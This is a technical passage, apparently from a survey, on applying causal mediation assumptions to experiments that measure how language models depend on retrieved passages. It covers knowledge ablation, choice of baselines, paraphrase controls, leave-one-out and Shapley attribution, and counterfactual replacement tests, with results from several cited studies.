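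An example in Andrews and Didelez (2020), *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, shows how the condition can fail when the other assumptions appear to hold. The example is a study of whether knee replacement improves quality of life by making people walk faster. A hypothetical gene damages the knee, which slows walking in people who don't have surgery. In people who do, the joint is artificial, so the gene no longer affects walking, but the gene causes scarring, which lowers quality of life. Nothing confounds walking speed and quality of life within either group. But the people who would walk slowly without surgery are the same people who would scar with it, so the mediation formula gives the wrong answer.

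Andrews and Didelez simulated this case with a yes/no measure of quality of life. The formula was never off by more than 0.04 under settings they considered plausible, but an error of that size can be large relative to the effect. In one of those settings, the true direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017. Without the cross-world assumption, the same data were compatible with any direct effect from −0.42 to 0.57.

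Some researchers have responded by defining other effects to estimate, and *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) reviews the main ones. For interventional effects, each patient is given a dose drawn at random from those people take when they are not on the drug, rather than the patient's own. These effects need no cross-world assumption, but they describe a policy that few doctors would carry out. For separable effects, researchers split the cause into parts, as in Robins and colleagues' example of nicotine-free cigarettes. If nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and nothing else in a cigarette affects blood pressure, then the direct effect of smoking is the effect of smoking without nicotine. A future trial could test that by giving people nicotine-free cigarettes.

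### Why a frozen model is different

Andrews and Didelez note that checking cross-world independence in people would require a "crossover trial without carryover effects", in which a patient goes through one condition, returns exactly to their earlier state, and then goes through the other. This is rarely possible with people, but it is routine with a frozen model. The model's weights do not change between runs, and it keeps nothing from the first prompt when it processes the second.

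In the bridge example, the experimenter gets $Y(q,K(q^*))$, which is 0.60, by running the question about the bridge with an empty knowledge slot. The papers on patients call this quantity unobservable because one patient cannot start from the same state twice. They do not discuss language models, but their reason does not apply to a frozen model, which can start from the same state twice.

Robins and colleagues would probably also accept this experiment by their own standards, because changing only the copy of the question that goes to the search software is a real manipulation, like removing the nicotine. Nabi and Benkeser show that the cross-world problem would become manageable for yes/no mediators if there were a marker, present from the start, of what each person's mediator would be under the other condition. For infection after vaccination, the marker would identify the people who would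 catch the disease if unvaccinated. A retrieval system needs no marker, because one can run the search under the other condition and see what it returns.

Ordinary confounding is also absent, because the experimenter chooses the question and passage in each prompt. A model may know less about obscure bridges, and the search may find less about them, but each bridge is tested both with and without its passage. Cross-world dependence does no harm either, because direct runs keep each question with its own search result. The mediation formula would mix results from different questions, so if the model were weakest on the questions for which the reference search returns least, the formula would not capture that connection.

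The model must be the same in both runs. This can fail if a provider updates it without notice or a chat product stores memories between conversations. The argument also covers only the text in a single prompt. It does not cover the inside of the model, where a passage changes many interacting components at once, or agents (models that act in several steps), where an earlier step can influence both a later search and the final answer.

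### "Knowledge removed" is more than one treatment

Consistency is the assumption that the outcome researchers observe is the one their definitions refer to. Imai and colleagues point out that it would fail if people responded differently to a mediator value that arose naturally than to the same value assigned by an experimenter. For example, patients might well respond differently to aspirin they chose to take than to aspirin a doctor ordered. A language model receives only tokens, so a passage pasted in by hand has the same effect as a retrieved one if the two prompts are identical, including the headings and the order of the text.

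The harder problem is that a passage can be removed in many ways. An experimenter can delete it along with its heading, leave an empty heading, write "No documents found", or substitute an unrelated passage of the same length. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the probability of "1889" is 0.90 with the bridge passage in place. It falls to 0.60 after a clean deletion, 0.52 with an unrelated passage, and 0.45 with "No documents found", because the notice makes the model less likely to give a definite answer. The effect of the bridge passage is then 0.30, 0.38 or 0.45, and all three are correct because each measures a different edit.

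In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) describe this as a failure of treatment variation irrelevance, the assumption that all versions of a treatment have the same effect. They observe that an edit is well defined as a change in tokens, but the change in meaning it is supposed to represent is not, because the new wording brings other changes with it. In their experiment, swapping the patient's gender in medical questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, but paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so most of the apparent effect of gender may have been an effect of editing. The systems in *Counterfactual VQA* had a similar problem, because their accuracy depended heavily on what replaced a missing input.

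Epidemiologists have several ways of dealing with treatments that come in more than one version, and Yang and colleagues apply them to prompts. One can describe the edit so exactly that only one version fits, try several versions and show that the result is stable, or settle for an average over versions. An exact description is usually available for a question about a particular retrieval system, because the right replacement is whatever text that system inserts when its search finds nothing. For a general claim such as "this model relies on its context", no single version is the right one, and an effect that appears with only one version is weak evidence.

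### Prompts that can be run but would never occur

Positivity requires every combination of cause and mediator to have some chance of occurring within each background group. Without it, the mediation formula requires averages over combinations that no patients have. In the data that Robins and colleagues discuss, for example, nobody smoked cigarettes without nicotine, so estimating the effect of doing so requires assumptions about how nicotine works.

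Positivity formally holds for a model because an experimenter can create any missing combination. But a model responds to every prompt, including prompts unlike anything in its training data. If the instructions read "Answer only from the documents below" and the experimenter deletes the documents, the model may refuse to answer, and the probability of "1889" may fall from 0.90 to nearly zero. The deletion caused that drop, but the drop doesn't show that the model doesn't know when the bridge opened, because the contradictory prompt could account for most of it.

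It helps to write instructions that make sense with and without the passage, such as "Use the documents below if there are any", so they can stay the same in both runs. It also helps to choose an altered prompt that real users would sometimes produce. A question with no passage is ordinary because searches sometimes fail. The prompt needed for the pure indirect effect, "Name a year" followed by a passage about a minor railway bridge, is much stranger. This is another reason to prefer knowledge ablation, which keeps the user's question.

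### Averages and particular answers

A model's next-token probabilities are fixed for a given prompt, so an experimenter who can read them doesn't need repeated samples. If a service returns only text, the experimenter can estimate the probabilities by sampling repeatedly. With 100 answers to each of the two prompts about the bridge, the standard error of the 0.30 difference would be about 0.06.

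A claim about one particular answer is harder to establish. Suppose the model had the passage and answered "1889". We cannot tell from the probabilities 0.90 and 0.60 whether it would have answered differently without the passage. They imply only that between 30% and 40% of runs would be right with the passage and wrong without it, which is between 33% and 44% of the runs that were right with it. The range can be much wider. If the probability is 0.50 both with and without a passage, then none of the answers that were right with it might have been wrong without it, or all of them might have been.

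To narrow this down, one has to say what stays the same between the real run and the imagined one. In the structural models that Andrews and Didelez describe, the random error terms stay the same. For a language model, the error terms are the random numbers that the software uses to choose each token. The Gumbel construction is one way to share them. For each candidate token $w$, the software draws a number $u_w$ evenly from between 0 and 1, computes

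$$g_w = -\log(-\log u_w),$$

and picks the token with the largest value of $\log p(w) + g_w$. This procedure picks each token with exactly its probability $p(w)$. For the counterfactual run, the experimenter removes the passage, which changes $p$, but uses the same values of $g$.

Suppose the only possible answers are "1889" and "1898", each a single token. The model answers "1889" whenever $g_{1898} - g_{1889}$ is below $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of "1889". This threshold is 2.20 with the passage and 0.41 without it. The difference falls between the two thresholds in 30% of runs, and in these runs removing the passage changes the answer. With the passage, the model answers correctly in 90% of runs, so under this construction one in three correct answers depended on the passage.

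Other ways of sharing the random numbers preserve the same probabilities but can give a different fraction. The model's probabilities alone don't determine which fraction is right, so anyone reporting one should say how the random numbers were shared. The comparison also becomes less meaningful in long responses, because once the two runs produce different words, the shared numbers apply to unrelated sentences. Most studies avoid the issue by measuring only how answers tend to change. *Did the Model Use That?* does this by comparing one answer with four new ones.

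### When retrieval is only logged

Comparing past answers that came with a passage to past answers that came without one brings back mediator-outcome confounding, because a question's difficulty affects both what the search finds and what the model can answer without a passage. Companies may still make this comparison because they have far more logs than controlled experiments.

Take an invented set of questions, half about famous topics and half about obscure ones. The probability of a correct answer is:

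| | With a passage | Without a passage | Effect of the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous topics | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Obscure topics | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The average effect is 0.275. If the search finds a passage for 80% of the famous topics and 20% of the obscure ones, accuracy in the logs would be 90% with a passage and 34% without. That difference of 0.56 is about twice the real effect. A different system might search only when the model seems unsure, and so retrieve passages for 20% of the famous topics and 80% of the obscure ones. Accuracy in its logs would be 75% with a passage and 76% without, so the passages would look useless even though their average effect is still 0.275.

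Comparing famous topics with famous ones and obscure topics with obscure ones would give the right answer in both cases, but real logs don't record how well this model remembers a topic. The best way to measure that is to ask the model without a passage, and anyone who can do that can run the experiment instead of using logs. Logs can also violate positivity, because a system that always retrieves something has no records of answers without a passage. And they never contain the same question under two conditions from the same starting point, so any natural effect computed from them depends on cross-world independence.

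### Conditional front-door prompting

Some researchers use statistical adjustment even though they can run the model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* to choose between the different answers a model gives to one question. In their opening example, they ask GPT-3.5 Turbo for the middle name of an actress in the musical *Hairspray* and sample five chains of thought (written-out reasoning that ends in an answer). Three end in the wrong answer, "Jaret", and two in the right one, "Marie". Their method chooses "Marie", whereas a majority vote would choose "Jaret".

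They attribute such errors to internal bias, which they treat as a hidden common cause of the question and the answer. The front-door method can estimate an effect despite a hidden common cause. It requires a mediator that carries the whole effect and that the hidden cause does not influence. Zhao and colleagues use the chain of thought, $C$, as this mediator. The conditional version of the method also allows the external knowledge, $E$, to influence both the question and the chain. They arrive at

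$$P(A \mid do(Q)) = \sum_{c,e} P(e)\, P(c \mid q,e)\, P(A \mid c,q,e).$$

This formula does not adjust for the hidden cause. The full front-door formula removes the confounding by averaging over other questions that could have been asked, but Zhao and colleagues drop that average, arguing that the question is fixed. Summing the remaining expression over all possible chains gives $\sum_e P(e)\,P(A \mid q,e)$, the model's ordinary probability of each answer, averaged over versions of the knowledge. Running the model on each version and taking the average would give the same quantity without a causal graph.

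The assumptions behind the graph are also hard to accept:

- The chain of thought must carry the question's entire effect on the answer. But the question is still in the prompt when the model writes its answer. In their own tests on SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 66% of the time without writing any reasoning and 67% of the time with it, so it clearly can get from question to answer by another route.
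- Internal bias must affect the answer without affecting the chain of thought. The same weights produce both. In the *Hairspray* example, the mistake is in the chain, which picks the wrong actress.
- Internal bias must influence the question. A model's weights have no influence on which question a benchmark contains. The web text that trained the model may have shaped the people who wrote the questions, but this no longer matters once an experimenter has chosen a question and asked it.
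- The knowledge must come before the question. This is reasonable for benchmarks whose authors wrote questions from documents. In a retrieval system the question brings in the knowledge, so the knowledge is a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove the very effect that a knowledge ablation measures.

Direct intervention needs none of these assumptions.

In practice, Zhao and colleagues alter the knowledge by replacing the names and other entities most relevant to the question, then generate new chains of thought from each altered version. Among the new chains that resemble the original, they use the share that end in a different answer as their estimate of $P(A \mid c,q,e)$. If every such chain still ended in "Marie", the estimated probability of "Marie" would be zero. The estimate therefore measures how readily an answer changes when the knowledge does, which makes it closer to a counterfactual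 replacement test than to a front-door estimate.

The method seems to work for choosing answers. Averaged over four datasets, its accuracy was 40.6% with Llama-3-8B and 48.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 36.3% and 45.3% for a majority vote. Favouring answers that respond to the supplied knowledge could produce this gain whether or not the causal graph is right. Zhao and colleagues do not compare their estimated effects with effects measured by direct runs, which would be the relevant test of the causal claim.

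### Direct runs and logs compared

| Assumption | Direct changes to the prompt | Logged data |
|---|---|---|
| No confounding of question and answer | Holds, because the experimenter sets the question | Doubtful, because users who ask different questions also write different prompts |
| No confounding of question and knowledge | Holds, because the experimenter sets both | Doubtful if the search also uses the user's history or location |
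| No confounding of knowledge and answer | Holds, because the experimenter sets the passage | Usually fails, because difficulty affects both retrieval and memory |
| No mediator-outcome confounder that the question changes | Not needed for a single prompt if the experimenter controls all of its text | Often fails when a system has several steps |
| Cross-world independence | Not needed, because $Y(q,k^*)$ is a prompt that can be run | Needed for natural effects, and impossible to test from the logs |
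| Consistency | Holds for an exact edit, but "knowledge removed" has many versions | Has the same problem, and also requires a record of the full prompt |
| Positivity | Any prompt can be run, but the result may not apply to ordinary use | Fails if the system always retrieves something |
| Shared sampling noise | Needed only for claims about one particular answer | Needed for the same claims, and logs rarely record the random numbers |

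## Experiments that remove knowledge from the prompt

A knowledge ablation compares a model's results on two prompts, one that contains the passages and one that replaces them with something else, by subtracting one result from the other. The details of the two prompts can greatly affect the difference. In one small study, its sign depended on what replaced the passages.

### The procedure

To measure how much a model's answers depend on a passage, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

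1. Fix everything except the passage, including the question, the instructions, the other passages, the sampling settings, and whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering.
2. Run the model with the passage and record its answer and the probability of that answer.
3. Delete the passage, or put neutral text of the same length in its place, and run the model again.
4. If the model's probabilities are not available, collect several answers to each prompt.
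5. For each question, compute the change in the log-probability of the original answer and the change in how often the model gives the right answer.
6. Average the changes over all the questions and compute an interval around the average by bootstrapping.

Keeping the rest of the prompt constant includes keeping the labels on the other passages. If deleting the second of five passages renumbers passage 3 as passage 2, an answer that cites "[3]" becomes less likely for a reason unrelated to the lost information. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *The Laws of Context Allocation* by giving every document a permanent label.

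Running the unaltered prompt twice is also useful. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports doing this 147 times at a low temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). The two answers matched word for word in only 88% of cases, but 115 were correct in one set and 114 in the other, so the noise changed some of the wording but had almost no effect on overall accuracy.

Liu and colleagues divide the drop in log-probability by the number of tokens in the response. This makes long and short responses comparable, but it dilutes effects that fall on a single word. For example, if deleting a passage lowers the log-probability of one token in a 20-token response by 6 and doesn't affect the others, the score is only 0.3.

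Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured the effect of this dilution. They changed a fact in the passages, then labelled a claim as coming from the passages if the answer changed with it and from memory if it did not. They then tested how well various scores could tell the two kinds of claim apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing probabilities with and without the context scored 0.79 on average at the disputed word, but about 0.7 over the whole sentence. When a fact sits in a few identifiable tokens, it is therefore better to score only those tokens.

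The scored response should also stay the same when an experiment compares prompts of different sizes. Liu and colleagues found that models given more passages write longer and more hedged responses, which shrinks the per-token differences. When they scored the response the model wrote for each prompt, their test flagged as used up to 37% of the passages that contained no answer. When they scored one fixed text for every prompt, the rate returned to about its intended level. Some of the flags may have been correct, though, because a new response can draw on a passage that doesn't contain the answer.

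Bootstrapping estimates how much the average would vary with a different set of questions. The experimenter draws 200 questions at random from a set of 200, allowing repeats, and averages their effects. Both runs of a question stay together in every draw. The experimenter repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. Fasolino had 147 runs but only 37 distinct questions, and resampled the questions. Resampling the runs would have made the intervals too narrow, because repeated runs of one question are not independent evidence.

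### What to put in the passage's place

Deleting the knowledge is simplest, but it shortens the prompt and changes the position of later passages. Replacing it with filler text keeps the length and positions the same but makes the prompt look odd. Replacing it with irrelevant passages keeps the prompt looking like an ordinary retrieval prompt, but the passages can distract the model or lead it to decline to answer.

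Fasolino's control runs show how far apart these baselines can be. The model was a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the questions were about well-known people and places:

| Supplied context | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| None | 83.7% | 0% |
| True passages about other topics | 0% | 100% |

The retrieved passages lowered accuracy by 6 points compared with no context and raised it by 78 points compared with irrelevant passages. The standard prompt told the model to answer only from the supplied context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". Given irrelevant passages, the model always gave that reply, even to questions it could answer from memory, so the 78-point gain mostly measures compliance with the instruction. The 6-point drop does not isolate the effect of the passages either, because the no-context prompt replaced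 that instruction with one to use the model's own knowledge.

The baseline seems to matter much less when an experiment removes only one of several passages. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam found that Qwen-3 8B answered 28.5% of questions correctly after they deleted an important passage and 27.0% after they replaced it with one that did not support the answer. In a smaller test, they chose the substitute at random, by its similarity to the question, or by its similarity to the passage it replaced. Accuracy was 35.4% in all three cases.

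Liu and colleagues got similar results from deleting documents and from replacing them with neutral text of the same length. They used each method to rank the documents in a prompt, then checked how many of the intended answers the top documents contained. Deletion beat a random ranking by 14 points, and neutral text beat it by 13. The two methods probably agree because a prompt with several passages left still looks normal, so deletion doesn't make the model more likely to refuse.

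Anyone who removes the whole context should therefore report at least two baselines. If the baselines disagree as much as Fasolino's did, the disagreement is more informative than either number.

### Comparing an edit with harmless rewording

Any edit to a prompt can change some answers, even if it preserves the meaning. Yang and colleagues found that paraphrasing a sentence in medical questions changed almost as many answers as swapping the patient's gender. As a control, they propose also paraphrasing each prompt, changing about the same share of the tokens as the edit of interest, and testing whether the edit of interest changes the model's output more than the paraphrase does.

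The targeted edit and the paraphrase it is compared with must be of similar size. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens that a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that flipped on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. A mismatch in size would therefore make the targeted edit look less important than it is if the paraphrase were heavier, or more important if it were lighter.

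They compare six ways of measuring the change:

| Metric | What it measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of prompts where the answer changes | Misses shifts that do not change the answer |
| Mutual information | How well the answers before the edit predict those after it | Same, and fails when nearly all answers are alike |
| Phi coefficient | Correlation between yes/no answers before and after | Same as mutual information |
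| KL divergence | How far the probabilities move on each prompt | Needs token probabilities and has no direction |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | The same, but symmetric and with a fixed maximum | Same as KL divergence |
| Regression coefficient | Average shift in a direction chosen in advance | Needs an edit that can go in two opposite directions |

The KL divergence between the original probabilities $P$ and the new ones $Q$ is $\sum_k P(k)\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$, where $k$ runs over the possible answers. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the most likely answer is still "yes", so the change does not add to the flip rate, but the KL divergence is 0.05. In simulations where Yang and colleagues set the true effect, the two divergences detected moderate effects that the first three metrics mostly missed.

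They then revisited a study of 100 medical cases that had reported models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three questions about treatment, five metrics and two Llama models. Only five results were significant after correction for the number of tests, and all five came from adding exclamations and expressive language on the smaller model. None of the gender edits had an effect distinguishable from that of paraphrasing.

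Edits had to be compared with paraphrases as well as with the model's own randomness. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated sampling of the unaltered prompt, but 12 of those 14 showed no more change than paraphrasing did.

The paraphrase control can still detect a large effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers, 84 points more than paraphrasing did. The tests may have missed weaker effects, because 100 cases is a small sample and the correction for multiple tests was strict. Some paraphrases may also have altered the meaning, which would make the effect of swapping the gender harder to detect. The 115 tests that found no significant effect are therefore weak evidence that the models ignore gender.

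The same control applies to retrieved passages, which Yang and colleagues did not study. In an invented example, deleting a passage changes the answer to 30% of questions, and rewording it thoroughly while keeping all its facts changes the answer to 12%. Only the 18-point difference is evidence that the lost information mattered. Deleting an equally long but irrelevant passage would be another reasonable control.

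### Removing one passage at a time

When a prompt contains several passages, the usual method is leave-one-out. The experimenter removes one passage, measures the change, puts it back and moves on to the next. This takes one run per passage plus one with the full prompt.

Liu and colleagues tested whether leave-one-out finds the right passages, using prompts in which exactly two documents contained answers. When the other documents were about unrelated topics, matching keywords between the question and the documents was almost perfect and did better than leave-one-out. When the others were about the same topic, keyword matching fell to chance. On prompts with three such documents, it scored 0.44 and leave-one-out scored 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 24 documents, leave-one-out still scored 0.82. Unrelated distractors make this kind of test too easy because topic alone identifies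 the documents that contain answers.

If a method also treats the user's question as a removable piece, the question can receive nearly all the credit for the response, because removing it disrupts the response whatever the passages contain (*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, 2026).

Jain and Vedam applied single removals to questions that usually need facts from two articles. They altered one of the five passages that a keyword search had picked for each question. These are the shares of correct answers:

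| Questions and model | All five passages | One removed | One replaced | One duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3 8B | 58.5% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen-3 8B | 54.0% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 51.0% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5.2 | 69.0% | 48.0% | 49.0% | 67.0% |

In the first row, removing the passage caused a 30-point drop, with a 95% interval from 22.5 to 37.5. Jain and Vedam chose passages that were likely to matter, preferring those that the model reported using and that the dataset marks as supporting the answer, so removing an average retrieved passage would presumably have a smaller effect.

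The prompt also instructed the model to use only the provided context. In one case, Qwen correctly gave the population of the county around a Kansas fishing lake as 9,984, with confidence 0.9. Without the passage about the county, it answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. It may have been unable to recall the number, or it may have been able to but followed the instruction. A separate run removed all five passages, which might have helped to distinguish these explanations, but it also changed the instruction. Its context section instructed the model to answer from its own knowledge, so the fall in accuracy from 58% to 22% can't be attributed to the missing passages alone.

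### Redundant passages and joint dependence

Leave-one-out can fail badly when two passages contain the same fact. Suppose two passages both give 1889 as the year the railway bridge opened. The probability of "1889" is 0.90 with both passages, 0.89 with either one, and 0.60 with neither (these numbers are invented, as are the others in the table below). Removing only the first passage lowers the probability by 0.01, and so does removing only the second. Each passage therefore looks useless, even though removing both lowers the probability by 0.30.

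When a question needs two facts, the effects of removing each one separately add up to far more than the effect of removing both. For example, if one passage names the bridge's engineer and another gives the engineer's year of birth, a question about when the bridge's engineer was born needs both passages. Removing either one therefore has almost as large an effect as removing both.

| | Both present | One present | Neither | Effect of each single removal | Effect of removing both | Shapley value of each |
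|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one fact | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Two facts needed together | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.425 |

The last column shows a common remedy from game theory, the Shapley value, which is the average amount a passage adds over all the orders in which the passages could enter the prompt. The first copy of the bridge fact adds 0.29 if it enters first and 0.01 if it enters second, for an average of 0.15. Shapley values add up to the effect of removing all the passages. Calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation, because five passages can form 32 different prompts and 20 passages can form more than a million, so researchers estimate them from a sample. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared Shapley values with leave-one-out for choosing which passages to keep, and found leave-one-out less accurate but reasonable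 when computing power is limited.

A Shapley value also doesn't show why a passage received it, since two passages that each added 0.15 independently would get the same values as the two copies. Reporting the results of single and joint removals side by side is more informative.

Jain and Vedam removed supporting passages from the prompt for 51 HotpotQA questions where the search had found at least two. They scored answers by F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one. Removing one supporting passage lowered F1 by 0.205 on average, removing the other lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493.

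These averages make the interaction look larger than it is. If half of the questions depended only on the first passage and half only on the second, each single removal would cause half the loss of removing both, even with no interaction. Comparing the removals question by question avoids this problem. In that comparison, removing both passages reduced performance by only 0.046 more than the worse single removal.

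Better evidence comes from the seven of 51 questions (14%) where removing either supporting passage alone did no harm but removing both did. One question asked about a series of novels, and its supporting articles were on *Animorphs* and *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. The model kept its answer when either article was missing and named a different series when both were. In such cases the model needs only one of the two passages, though Jain and Vedam call them complementary. Two copies of a fact would produce the same pattern, and leave-one-out would give both articles a score of zero.

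The same failure appears when the pieces removed are AI agents instead of passages. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent's leave-one-out credit falls to zero once a clone can do the same work.

Real documents often repeat facts, and screening questions by removing text can hide this. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines a filter that masks each part of a page in turn, selects the part whose removal hurts the answer most, and discards ambiguous cases. Of 145 questions, the filter kept 68% of those whose fact appeared once and 37% of those whose fact had a copy. This reduced the share of questions with copies from 21% to 12%. A benchmark built this way would make leave-one-out look more reliable than it is on ordinary documents.

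When a prompt contains redundant passages, the order of the leave-one-out scores can still be useful even if their sizes are misleading, because real copies are rarely perfect substitutes. Liu and colleagues found that leave-one-out beat a random ranking by 14 points on such prompts.

A cheaper check than Shapley values uses four conditions. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, run the model with no context, with the full context, with the highest-scoring passages removed, and with only those passages. From the accuracies they compute

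$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{only} - \text{none}}{\text{full} - \text{none}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{\text{full} - \text{removed}}{\text{full} - \text{none}}.$$

With probabilities in place of accuracies, one of the two bridge passages has a sufficiency of (0.89 − 0.60)/0.30 = 0.97 and a necessity of (0.90 − 0.89)/0.30 = 0.03. High sufficiency with low necessity indicates that the passage's information is also available elsewhere in the prompt.

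### When the other copy is in the weights

A fact supplied in the prompt may also be stored in the model's weights, where editing the prompt cannot remove it. For example, if the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.97 when given the Paris passage and 0.95 without it, the passage has an effect of only 0.02. Because the probability was already 0.95, no passage could have raised it by more than 0.05.

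When a passage that names Lyon as the capital replaces the original, the probability of "Lyon" is 0.82, compared with 0.001 without any passage. Low dependence on a fact therefore does not mean that the model ignores the text.

The two numbers are useful for different decisions. The 0.02 means that someone who wants to shorten the prompt can drop the Paris passage and lose almost nothing, but it would badly mislead someone worried about false passages.

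Trinh and colleagues raise this as a problem for attribution scores in general. In their example, a passage correctly explains that a function works in an old version of the Python library pandas, but the model already knows this, so the passage may score near zero, just as an irrelevant passage would. To study this overlap between the model's knowledge and the passages, they fine-tuned models on documents and compared how leave-one-out and similar methods ranked passages before and after fine-tuning. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings.

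They regard such changes as a failure, because the passage supports the answer just as well after training. That is right if the score is meant to measure support, but a score meant to measure dependence should fall once the model can answer without the passage.

Abbas and colleagues give more direct evidence that deletion and replacement give different results. They labelled a claim as contextual if it changed when the passages were replaced. Leave-one-out scores separated contextual claims from remembered ones only weakly, at 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, not far above chance. One would expect this if the models often followed passages about things they already knew. The models were all from 2024 and had at most 14 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

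### Facts that the weights contain but the model does not recall

The no-context run is used to measure parametric memory, but it only shows what the model recalls when asked a particular question in a particular way, and the weights may contain more knowledge than that.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026), a Google Research study, separates the two. It uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions or tasks about each. A model "encodes" a fact if it can reproduce it in a setting that resembles its training data. In one such task, the model is given the Wikipedia text that comes just before the answer, typically about 100 words, and has to continue it. In another, it is given the same text followed by a question. The text does not contain the answer, and the model has to be right in more than half of its gradable responses.

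The model counts as knowing a fact only if it passes the same threshold on each of four questions without the Wikipedia text. Two ask for the answer directly, and two give the answer and ask for the subject. For example, a model might correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% when they had to answer immediately, and 11% to 12% when they could reason first. Recall failed most often on rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from obscure ones, but of the facts it encoded, it recalled 85% of the popular ones and 63% of the obscure ones.

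Some of the difference between encoding and recall comes from how they are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either encoding task, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly, so a model will fail a single ordinary question less often than these figures suggest. The facts also all come from Wikipedia, which AI companies use heavily in training. Encoding rates would be much lower for private documents.

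In an ablation, the no-context result depends on whether the model can reason before answering. Among models trained to do so, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. A passage containing one of the recovered facts would have a large effect with reasoning off and perhaps none with it on.

The second consequence is that a large effect doesn't necessarily mean the supplied text contained the answer. In Calderon and colleagues' encoding task, the text brings out an answer that it does not contain. A retrieved passage could do the same, as in the earlier example of a passage on French politics that makes "Paris" more likely without naming the capital.

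An extra run with the answer blanked out of the passage can show how much of the effect arises this way. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the model names Oasis with probability 0.20 without the passage, 0.55 with the blanked passage and 0.92 with the full one. The passage's total effect is 0.72, but 0.35 of that occurs even when the answer is blanked out. An ordinary ablation would measure only the total, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of reading the name in the passage.

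## Experiments that replace knowledge with something else

Deleting the Paris passage barely changed the model's answer, but replacing it with a false passage naming Lyon changed the answer completely. Counterfactual replacement relies on this difference. If the model gives an answer that only the edited passage supports, that answer almost certainly came from the prompt.

### How a replacement test works

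To test whether a model uses the passage about the railway bridge, an experimenter first asks it when the bridge opened, without supplying the passage, and records its answer, say 1889. The experimenter then changes the opening year to 1902 throughout the passage, adds the passage to the prompt and asks again. An answer of 1902 counts as following the context, 1889 counts as following memory, and anything else, including a refusal, counts as neither.

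The alternative should be of the same type as the original. A passage saying that the bridge opened in "Belgium" instead of 1889 would make no sense, so the model might ignore it. The edit also has to remove any other clues to the original answer. If the passage still mentions the bridge's centenary in 1989, a model that answers "1889" may have inferred it from the text.

Studies differ most in how they establish the model's own answer. Some ask the question with no context, some use the answer the model gave with the unedited passage, and some ask the model to give its own answer while the edited passage is in the prompt. Only the no-context method measures what the model recalls without a passage.

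### Early results

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated the procedure in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their software found questions whose answer was a person, organization, place, date or number, and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type. In one example, it replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war in 1917. The model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

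They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unedited passage. If $p_o$ stands for the share of these on which the model still gives the original answer after the edit, and $p_s$ for the share on which it gives the substitute, their memorization ratio equals

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

The ratio leaves out every answer that matches neither the original nor the substitute. A model that gives the original answer 10% of the time, the substitute 10% of the time and something else 80% of the time therefore has a ratio of 0.5, the same as a model that splits evenly between the two. This was a problem in practice because the edited passages often led to other answers, most of them wrong.

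Their main model was T5, a text generator they trained to answer questions from one retrieved passage. When they trained it on Natural Questions, it rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and on some test sets it gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. When they trained it on questions about news articles, that figure reached 75%. Larger versions of T5 had higher memorization ratios.

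These results depended heavily on how the model was trained. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) studied FiD, a reader trained with several passages per question. FiD answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA. It did so more often when the retrieved passages were less likely to contain the answer.

*ClashEval* (2024) then separated cases where only the model's own answer was right from cases where only the context was right:

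| Model | Kept its correct answer against wrong context | Adopted wrong context | Adopted correct context when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
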